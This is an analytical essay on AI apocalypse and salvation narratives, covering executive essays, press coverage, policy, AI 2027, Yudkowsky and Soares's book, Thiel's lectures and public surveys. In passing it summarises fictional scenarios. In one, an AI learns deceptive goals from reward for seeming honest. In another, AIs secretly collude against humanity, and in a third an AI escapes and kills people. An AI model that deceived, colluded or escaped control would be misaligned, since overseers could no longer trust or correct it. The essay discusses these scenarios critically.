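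A text's adherence is *P* − *A*, where *P* is the weighted number of supporting passages per thousand words and *A* is the weighted number of opposing ones. Its balance is the smaller of *P* and *A* divided by *P* + *A*, which ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. For example, a thousand-word essay with five utopian sentences, which count double, and four acknowledged risks, which count once, has an adherence of 10 − 4 = 6 and a balance of 4/14, or about 0.29.

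The average adherence score was about 13, but scores ranged from about −23, for a 2023 text by Amodei, to 55, for a 2024 essay by Altman. Another Altman text from 2024 scored below 10. Pérez-Urbina concludes that the executives don't share a single outlook, and he warns that an author's scores may differ between texts because they were written for different audiences.

The two most common signs of the doctrine were the utopian future and technology as the engine of progress, and ten of the 14 texts contained both. These codes are also the closest to the Singularity story, in which history is already heading towards a perfected world. But Pérez-Urbina had no code for a corrupt present, hatred of the body, a sudden break or a judgement, and he leaves the quasi-religious side of this writing to later research. His scores therefore measure faith in progress, and an executive could score highly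 by promising cheaper medicine. Scoring the heads of drug companies on the same codes would provide a useful comparison.

Thirteen of the texts acknowledged some risk from AI, and in all 13 the author then gave a reply that Pérez-Urbina counts as support for the doctrine. He finds it "particularly insidious" when that reply is a technical fix. This result is partly built into his scoring. Acknowledging a risk takes one point off a text's adherence and proposing a technical remedy adds two, so an engineer who warns that a model could help poisoners and suggests a filter scores higher than one who doesn't mention the risk. Refuting a worry also counts as support, even if the worry is mistaken. But people can recommend a technical remedy without worshipping technology, as they do when they recommend brakes for cars.

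Pérez-Urbina also reports that the texts became more extreme and mostly more enthusiastic after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Pichai went from −6 in 2020 to 29 in 2025, and Khosla from −1 in 2017 to 32 in 2024. These changes are large, but only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before the launch and one from after it. Taneja's texts are from 2018 and 2022, and the other four men's are all from 2023 or later.

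Ten of the 14 texts come from those later years, which makes some of his other evidence weaker than it looks. For instance, he points out that four of the five texts with the most utopian passages are recent, but a random draw of five from the 14 would include at least four recent texts about 55 per cent of the time. Ten texts are also more likely than four to include the highest and lowest scores, even if nobody has changed their mind.

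Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that his weights are subjective, and because he published them, others can see where they matter. A second coder working independently would show whether other people read the sentences the same way, although agreement can be misleading. Two coders who each marked a tenth of the sentences at random would agree on about 82 per cent of them, mostly because both had left the same ones unmarked.

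### Extinction in the British press

Newspapers reach more people than executives' essays do. For her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) searched a database of British newspapers for articles about AI as a threat to human existence, covering the six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Of the 423 results, 196 were relevant, and these came from 33 newspapers. She then closely read five of them, from the Daily Mail, The Independent, The Guardian, The Times and The Herald in Scotland.

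Most of the 196 articles mentioned extinction only in passing. Even in the five Horváthová chose, the writers said little about how machines might kill everyone. They typically quoted a famous person on the danger, then moved on to jobs, disinformation, competition with China or, in The Herald, the prospects for Scottish life sciences. This is her most useful finding for comparing such coverage with the old story of apocalypse and salvation, because the articles include a catastrophe but barely explain how it would happen and describe no new world afterwards.

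Horváthová's conclusion that the coverage is alarmist and sensational fits some of the articles in her sample better than others. The Daily Mail's writer asked whether we were creating a monster and suggested giving up AI development. But The Guardian ran a headline saying that the apocalypse wasn't coming, and the two Oxford professors in The Times argued that humans were still in control. Horváthová picked the five articles for variety, adding more until she stopped finding new themes, so the sample doesn't show what share of the coverage was alarmist. She says that she is left-wing and opposed to talk of distant AI disasters, and that she began the project because she had noticed how much of it there was in the news.

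Her criticism of whom the journalists quoted is stronger. All the sources in the five articles were men from richer countries, and only the Guardian writer questioned the motives of those giving the warnings. Journalists who quote a warning from Altman should tell readers that he sells the product. But the extinction story didn't create journalists' reliance on industry sources. An earlier study that Horváthová cites found that a third of the sources in British coverage of AI in 2018 came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Geoffrey Hinton, whom the newspapers also quoted often, had just left Google so he could speak about the danger.

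Horváthová also says that all five articles mention people or organisations connected with effective altruism without naming the movement. That could be a failing in the reporting, but readers have to trust her to identify the connections, and she gets at least one wrong. She names Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded.

### Whether the story moves governments

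Critics often worry that imaginary disasters will distract politicians from real harms. In *AI Going Rogue?*, an article in AI and Ethics, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that this is already happening. In their account, talk of extinction raises the stakes as high as possible, and talk of a sudden takeover suggests there is very little time to act. Numerical probabilities then make these claims look scientific and give the people who write them the status of experts. Because the public and politicians have limited attention, monopolies and discriminatory policing receive less of it.

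Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Commission later appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who gives such warnings, to chair a group working on its code of practice for AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their models for catastrophic risks.

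Some of the examples suggest that the extinction story has limited influence on policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also credit Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to move extinction risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen's manifesto calls the precautionary principle "our enemy", and Pérez-Urbina records that Vance told an international summit in early 2025 that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety. Measuring the story's influence would require comparing laws and regulators' budgets from before and after 2023, and checking whether work on discrimination or monopoly shrank as work on catastrophe grew. Experiments could test whether people who hear about extinction care less about present harms.

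Most of the article is about academic papers. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases in September 2024, found 188 different publications and narrowed them down to 81. At least two of the researchers read each one. They found that many authors compare AI with humans, shift from discussing existing systems to discussing conscious ones, and calculate when disaster will strike. They also detect an "almost messianic confidence" in some papers that machines will become conscious. Those papers have no messiah, so "messianic" seems to mean only that the confidence is very strong.

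Their objection to numbers also has a drawback. A probability of 5 per cent can sound more scientific than it is, but if a forecaster gives many such probabilities, readers can show that they are wrong by counting how often the predicted events occur. That is much harder with "plausible", the word the three authors prefer, because it is compatible with almost any result.

The reviewers are more persuasive about what the 81 papers omit. Hardly any discuss who owns the chips, where the electricity will come from or what rival states will do. About six months after the reviewers ran their search, a group of forecasters published a story almost entirely about these questions.

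### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 1.5 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. The figure reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September, when the company makes roughly a year's progress every week. The scenario puts dates on the feedback loop Good described, but it also limits the loop's speed. By September, 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher are running at 50 times human speed, yet research goes only 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

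China, which is short of chips, steals one of the models. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has learned the wrong goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, except in a few areas where researchers could check the facts, rewarded answers that looked honest whether or not they were. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down.

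The story then splits into two endings. If the committee races on, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to build a joint successor that serves their own aims. People grow rich and idle, and then the machines kill them with a plague. If the committee slows down, researchers replace Agent-4 with systems they can understand. A few people control the machines, most people live comfortably on a basic income, new cures arrive every week, and humans spread into space.

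*AI 2027* follows much of the old plot of apocalypse and salvation. Humanity reaches its limit, hands its work to a successor and passes a point of no return within months. Both endings also include a new world, which sets the scenario apart from a disaster film. In the bad ending, laboratories and solar panels fill the planet, and all that remains of humanity is a breed of humanlike creatures that sit at desks and approve of whatever the machines do.

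Some important parts of the apocalypse story are missing from *AI 2027* or out of order. In Revelation the plagues come before paradise, whereas the bad ending of *AI 2027* puts paradise first, which is closer to a folk tale about a bargain with the devil. Nobody judges the dead, and virtue saves no one, since the whole human race lives or dies by one committee's decision. Agent-4 isn't evil either. *AI 2027* compares its concern for people to our concern for insects. Most importantly, *AI 2027* doesn't guarantee either a happy or a sad ending.

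The happy ending depends on something like a saviour, a machine that is far cleverer than people but still does what they want, like Good's docile machine. OpenBrain has to build it within months while China catches up. An author who wants readers to believe in this machine has to explain how to make it, which is a question of engineering rather than genre.

### Why the forecasters wrote a story

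Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published a shorter scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls *AI 2027* the "promised sequel". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also rewrote the team's text to make it more readable. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, while his team had tried only to guess what would happen. He thinks it is dangerous to learn about the future from ordinary fiction, because its writers aren't trying to get reality right.

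He also said that writing a story makes forecasters notice things. In one of the team's war games, somebody suggested using advanced AI to build a lie detector that worked. The players realised that two hostile governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were keeping a treaty, which might allow agreements nobody would trust now. They also realised that a president could use the detector to test officials' loyalty, and in the game this led to a coup and a countercoup. An essay about computing trends would probably not have led anyone to that idea.

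Kokotajlo's other reason is accountability. A story with dates can be publicly proven wrong, and he expected people to mock his team in 2027 for whatever they had got wrong. By contrast, the announcement that the singularity has already begun includes no date that could prove it wrong.

The dates in *AI 2027* were always less firm than they look. When it was published, its authors described 2027 as the most likely single year but said their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates. In contrast, religious forecasters who use scripture to date the end of the world don't usually give a median estimate.

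A story made of best guesses can also mislead for a reason unrelated to religion. A forecaster who picks the likeliest event at every step may write a history with far fewer setbacks than real history has. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, because heads is the better guess every time. But that sequence comes up only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and on average four of the ten tosses are tails. Each added detail also makes the whole story less likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

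Some critics suspect that scenario writers choose an apocalypse and work backwards. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* says this of *AI 2027* and two later scenarios, one about mass unemployment among office workers and one about Europe's failure to keep up. The article's writer has published a book of hypothetical scenarios himself.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the opposite method, writing forwards one period at a time without aiming at any particular ending. They ran about 25 war games, and they threw away the first version and started again. This process led them to the bad ending. They then wrote the other branch because they "wanted to also depict a more hopeful way things could end". So if either ending was written backwards, it was the one in which humanity is saved. Their existing expectations could still have shaped the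 story they wrote forwards, and several of them had been worried about AI for years.

### What "millenarian" adds

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to its authors' "millenarian thought". Millenarians expect a perfected age to arrive soon and all at once. The reviewer mentions the "quasi-religious expectations" of people who work on advanced AI, and suspects that the scenario's authors reasoned backwards from a singularity.

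The reviewer's detailed argument is about computers and does not draw on any of this. AI researchers have more ideas than they can test, the reviewer says, because big experiments take days or weeks and use up scarce chips. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 automated programmers and keeps five million chips for experiments, or 25 for each programmer. The authors think those programmers would make research five times faster, while the reviewer estimates between 20 per cent faster and three times faster. The reviewer also finds it hard to believe that American leaders would be "jubilant" at the prospect of overturning the nuclear balance.

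These are good objections, whether or not millenarian ideas influenced *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* and the reviewer also agree that AI will automate AI research at some point and that progress will be very quick. If that belief is millenarian, the reviewer is a millenarian too, but one who expects the change slightly later. The word describes a mood, and it may explain why people who expect the world to end in a few years could call their position conservative, which puzzled the reviewer. But it can't show whether five is the right multiplier.

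The style of *AI 2027* may have persuaded more people than its plot did. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) notes that brief statements and open letters are easier to dismiss than a long report covered in "academic ornamentation", with data, appendices and rambling footnotes. He adds that Vance has said he read *AI 2027*. The research supplements give the scenario credibility, much as an angel's word does for the vision in an ancient apocalypse, but readers can check the supplements, as the Inference reviewer did.

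### A warning with an "if" in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley state their claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training and can't choose what goals a system ends up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods, no matter who built it, would have goals that leave no place for people and would be able to achieve them.

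The book also includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes and wipes out humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as only one way extinction could happen. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route or the date, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Soares told Wong that he now concentrates on "awareness raising" more than research, which helps explain why he and Yudkowsky wrote a short book for the general public with a parable at the head of each chapter.

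Compared with Revelation, the book lacks a date, a new world and any group of survivors, since even the machine's owners die. It also offers a way out, because nobody has to build the machine. The book calls for an international treaty under which no one could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without inspection, and for governments to bomb data centres that break the rules.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is closer to the warnings of the biblical prophets than to Revelation. The prophets often say that disaster will follow unless people change their ways, whereas the writers of apocalypses tend to describe an end that God has already fixed. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious that his prediction has failed. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably be glad to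 see theirs fail, and a critic who classifies their book as an apocalypse misses that they are trying to prevent the disaster they predict.

### Becker's criticism

Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in The Atlantic and found it much closer to the optimists than its title suggests. He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares share the technology executives' "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation", and that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who predict paradise. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, discusses Becker's review in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*.

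He is right that both sides believe a superintelligence is possible and could do almost anything. Yudkowsky also started out hopeful, as a young Extropian, before he came to his fears. But people can agree about a machine's power without sharing a fantasy of salvation, as with Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

The claim about interests is harder to defend. If governments adopted the treaty, Nvidia would lose many of its customers and OpenAI would have to stop building larger models. The book can help those companies only if people admire its picture of AI's power and ignore its advice, which could happen. Johnson recalls a television advertisement in which Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant Alexa+ killing him in several ways, so Amazon evidently thought that a joke about murderous AI would sell AI. He also notes that Tim Berners-Lee credited an Arthur C. Clarke story, in which the telephone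 network wakes up and destroys humanity, with inspiring his work on the internet. Neither example involves anyone asking the public to stop the technology.

Johnson also quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna (*The AI Con*), who say that nearly all those who warn of doom regard AI development as a net good. That describes some of the laboratory heads who have signed warnings about extinction, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, since they want to bomb data centres. Johnson compares Yudkowsky to Jonah because predicting people's destruction, he argues, only makes them more devoted. In the Bible, though, the Ninevites became devoted to God and gave up the conduct Jonah had condemned. If readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responded as the Ninevites did, they would stop building AI.

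### Thiel's Antichrist

In the autumn of 2025 Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. Their religious content was explicit. The Immanent Frame notes that Thiel drew on the Book of Revelation, the German jurist Carl Schmitt and René Girard, whose lectures he attended as a student at Stanford. Girard taught that people learn what to want by imitating one another, and that the resulting rivalries build up until a community turns on a scapegoat.

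Christians traditionally identify the Antichrist with the beast of Revelation, a deceiver who rules the world before the end. Thiel argued that such a ruler could come to power today by talking constantly about disaster, because people frightened of nuclear war, climate change and AI would accept a world government that promised peace and safety. He said that people in earlier centuries might have pictured the Antichrist as a mad scientist, but that now the Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science. He gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

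Bareis and colleagues name Thiel among those who moved extinction risk to the centre of American policy. This is odd because, although Thiel grants that new technology can be dangerous, he is at least as worried about the people who want to control it.

Thiel's lectures include a deceiver, a world divided between two sides, and an end that may be near. They share more with Revelation than either *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book does, but they don't include the Singularity. Thiel gives no date and doesn't expect machines to bring the new world. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. He uses the most biblical language of these speakers but makes one of the more modest forecasts, so a critic who measured belief in the Singularity by religious vocabulary would rank him far too high.

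Thiel also reverses the restrainer's role in the biblical story. In Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, something unnamed restrains the "man of lawlessness" and so delays the end. Schmitt valued this restrainer and thought Christian empires had once played the part. In Thiel's version, the people who want to restrain AI are working for the man of lawlessness.

Thiel raises a reasonable worry in the lectures that doesn't depend on the Antichrist. A treaty that limited everyone to eight chips would require powerful inspectors, who could abuse their power. People can weigh that danger against the danger from AI and design the inspections accordingly. Casting the treaty's supporters as servants of the Antichrist makes this harder, because the Antichrist is supposed to be especially good at seeming reassuring. The more carefully Yudkowsky's allies explained how they would limit the inspectors'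 power, the more they would look like his servants. Thiel also has investments in AI companies, which give him a financial reason to dislike such treaties.

His argument is uncomfortably close to some of the academic criticism. A scholar may dismiss a warning about AI because it sounds like an apocalypse, and an investor because it sounds like the Antichrist. Both have assigned the speaker a role in an old story without examining whether training can give a machine aims that its makers didn't choose.

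## Surveys and experiments on belief and attention

Bareis and colleagues can show that many papers discuss extinction and few discuss who owns the chips, but they can't show how this affects readers. Critics often assume that frightening stories about the future leave people less concerned about the harm AI does now. Nature's editors made this charge in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, and told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have since tested this assumption.

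### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports online experiments run in February, May and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

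In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its importance, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had had no effect, they could not have distracted people from present harms. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of those harms.

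| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | *P*, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

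A small *P* value means that chance alone would seldom produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *P* values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly larger than chance would explain. The one decrease deserves some weight because it is the largest change in the table and narrowly missed the threshold, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way for the June estimate, so a decrease of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

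Participants in June also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps they did not take the catastrophe seriously, or they rated harms such as biased software so high that the ten-point scale left too little room to rate catastrophe higher.

### Legislators, funders and editors

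Participants rated each risk separately, so they could become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks and offered them a petition, which come closer to measuring attention, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the political agenda.

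The events of 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news, provide some indirect evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three. Ford also increased its yearly funding for Timnit Gebru's research institute. But grants take months to arrange, so Ford may have made some of these decisions before the warnings.

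The British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, so the criticism had reached at least some legislators.

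It is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. Critics also blame them for attracting investment to AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. The same reasoning weakens the defence of the warnings, because ChatGPT also drew attention to bias and job losses, which might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

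Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, used to argue that talk of catastrophic risks distracts from present harms. He has since said publicly that he was wrong, and that campaigners on the two issues have often benefited from each other's work. A researcher could test the argument in newspapers by checking which articles editors drop when they run a story about extinction. An extinction story that replaces one about football does not reduce coverage of biased software.

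### Which warnings make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the strongest and weakest reasons to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

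Of the six, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. People aged 18 to 24 were more receptive to existential risk than most groups, but even they ranked it only fourth.

This method ranks the 18 messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them works, since one would come top even if none had any effect. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could change its score a lot. The mental health theme would have scored about average without one message that did very badly, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

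Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they lack direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. The first explanation fits badly with their own data on internet searches, because news of suicides linked to chatbots, which is also about death, prompted far more searches than extinction did.

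The team are campaigners who believe the extinction risk is real. They recommend talking about jobs and children partly because the resulting rules on testing and auditing could also help prevent a catastrophe. This strategy uses concern about present harms to win support for measures against extinction, which is almost the reverse of what critics fear.

The result also counts somewhat against the idea that an apocalyptic plot makes warnings about AI powerful, although the messages on existential risk described no new world after the disaster. Many Americans share a modest version of the story's hopeful half, one that doesn't require expecting history to end. In an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 48 per cent named curing diseases such as cancer among their three biggest hopes for AI, according to The Decoder.

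### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and, through the polling firm Morning Consult, to 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75 per cent of their own work by then, while American workers said 28 per cent.

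Anthropic staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI can do now. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. Nine in ten staff expected it to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public. Depending on the task, 19 to 40 per cent of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2 per cent of staff.

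The real gap may be slightly wider than these figures show. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, 박정환 (2026) explains that the public could answer "don't know", whereas staff could skip questions but not give that answer. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them. Including them would reduce the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent of everyone asked.

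Anthropic's researchers derived their most dramatic numbers by feeding each person's answers into the company's own model of the economy, not by asking anyone to forecast growth. The median implied growth rate for 2030 was 17.1 per cent among staff and 5.4 per cent among adults generally. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had directly asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public about growth, and the median answer in every group was 2.5 per cent.

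The two studies used different questions and samples, which may explain part of this difference. But people who say that AI will soon do most of their work may also never have drawn the conclusion about growth that Anthropic derives using its model. Karger and colleagues also found much more disagreement within each group than between groups, which fits poorly with the picture of the AI industry as a congregation with a single creed.

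### Faith, information or self-selection

Staff may expect more because they know more. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out that they have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff but only 26 per cent of the public said it cut a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less. TecnoAndroid objects that if privileged access explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about what AI can do today. But staff could know no more than the public about what AI can do today and still know more about how fast it is improving, because they have watched it develop.

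People who use AI more also expect more from it. Anthropic asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28 per cent expected it to manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56 per cent of regular users at work and 96 per cent of Anthropic's staff. This doesn't prove that use changes minds, because people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to try it. Nor does use account for most of the gap between workers and Anthropic's staff. The average worker expected AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their work, and the staff expected 75 per cent. Americans in technical jobs who regularly use AI expected 40 per cent, which is only about a quarter of the way from the average worker's figure to the staff's.

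Self-selection probably explains some of the rest. People who think AI will change everything have more reason to apply to Anthropic, and those who stop believing it have more reason to leave. Anthropic could measure this by polling recruits before their first day and again a year later. If their first answers matched their colleagues', selection would be the better explanation. If their answers changed later, the cause could be the unreleased models or working with colleagues who all expect the same thing. Comparing recruits in teams with different access to those models would help separate these two causes.

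Shared faith is harder to identify in a poll. Believers might be expected to exaggerate what AI can already do and to play down its harms. The staff on the whole did not exaggerate, and most expected American unemployment to pass 12 per cent in 2030, up from 4.2 per cent now. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. A critic could reply that suffering before the new world is part of the traditional apocalyptic story. But then cheerful and gloomy answers would both confirm the theory, which would make it very hard to test.

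A better test of faith is how people respond when they turn out to be wrong. Anyone will soon be able to check the staff's expectation for 2027, that AI will be able to carry out a study from start to finish. If it can't, researchers can ask the same people whether they have lowered their expectations for 2030. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 per cent when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults. Such a rise in a month is probably not chance, but it could reflect new evidence or the month's alarming headlines.

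Anthropic also has a commercial interest in high expectations, and its staff were answering their employer's poll. They may have been sincere, but an independent, anonymous poll would be more convincing.

### Religious belief and expectations of AI

Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* reports that, in the American Bible Society's 2024 survey of about 2,500 people, those most engaged with scripture agreed slightly more than the whole sample that AI's harms may outweigh its benefits (average agreement scores of 3.4 and 3.1). This suggests that people who know the Bible well are slightly less receptive to AI. Geraci's argument that belief in transcendent machines results from pervasive Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs might lead one to expect the opposite.

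Surveys like this measure whether people like AI, not what they think it will become. *God or the Machine?* similarly examines how religiosity relates to anxiety about AI among 1,021 Chileans, and to seeing AI as a threat among 411 religious Americans. A churchgoer may dislike AI because she expects it to become superhuman, or because her priest used it to write a sermon. To test Geraci's claim, researchers would have to ask whether people expect machines to surpass humanity and whether they hope to live on inside a machine.

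They would also need to ask how people were brought up. Geraci's theory can allow for atheists who keep the hopes of a religion they have left, and it would require most LessWrong members from religious families to have done this. If he is right, people who left an apocalyptic church should find uploading more attractive than otherwise similar people who never belonged to one.

The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans about the end of the world in general. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third said they expected it within their lifetime. According to PsyPost, each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, one of them technological. Those who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater danger and supported more extreme action to prevent it. Those who thought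 divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. A similar difference separates Moravec from Yudkowsky and Soares, though the survey did not ask about these authors.

Billet also told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. This seems to describe the laboratory researchers who told Jasmine Sun they feared a catastrophe but hoped to make AI safer and see an end to disease, though nobody has yet given them Billet's questionnaire.

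Even a clear link between religion and expectations of AI would be hard to interpret. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* links exposure to automation with a loss of religion in data on countries, city regions and individuals, and reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. If working with AI makes people less religious, it could also raise their expectations of AI by showing them what it can do. A survey might then find that atheists expect the most from AI even if none of them saw it as a substitute for God.

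## The record of the predictions, and whether a reading can count against them

If a survey found that people who grew up in apocalyptic churches expect the most from AI, that would help explain their expectations, but critics would need a further argument to show that the expectations are wrong. Ruby Thelot offers one in a February 2026 essay in Just Tech. Thelot divides prophecies of a new age into six stages, from a soiled world through tribulation to utopia, and finds all six in what people expect of superintelligence. Thelot concludes that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are mainly interesting for the old, buried fears they reveal.

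Thelot's own example shows why this doesn't follow. In the fifth stage, a higher power or a breakthrough saves humanity, as when scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who had really found an asteroid on course for Earth would tell a story with nearly the same stages, and officials who ignored her because she sounded like the Book of Revelation would be making a terrible mistake. The pattern fits both true and false warnings, so officials can't use it to tell them apart.

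Geraci claims much less. He writes that promises of machine transcendence shape public discussion and are therefore important "whether or not they are plausible". He is interested in the reasons these promises give governments and investors to fund robotics, which can be persuasive even if the predictions are wrong. Geraci could still be right about where the promise of uploading got its authority if someone uploads a mind in 2045, so readers can't learn from this part of his work whether to expect uploading.

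The genetic fallacy is easiest to see when an idea has an odd origin and good evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, and the daydream gives them no reason to doubt it.

The origin of a belief matters more when we hold it only because somebody told us. If a friend warns you that your bank is about to fail, and you learn that he dreamt it, you can reasonably stop worrying about his warning, though you haven't learned that the bank is safe. Similarly, critics can fairly argue that a forecaster's word is weak evidence because he badly wants to live forever, or because people who make such forecasts have nearly always been wrong.

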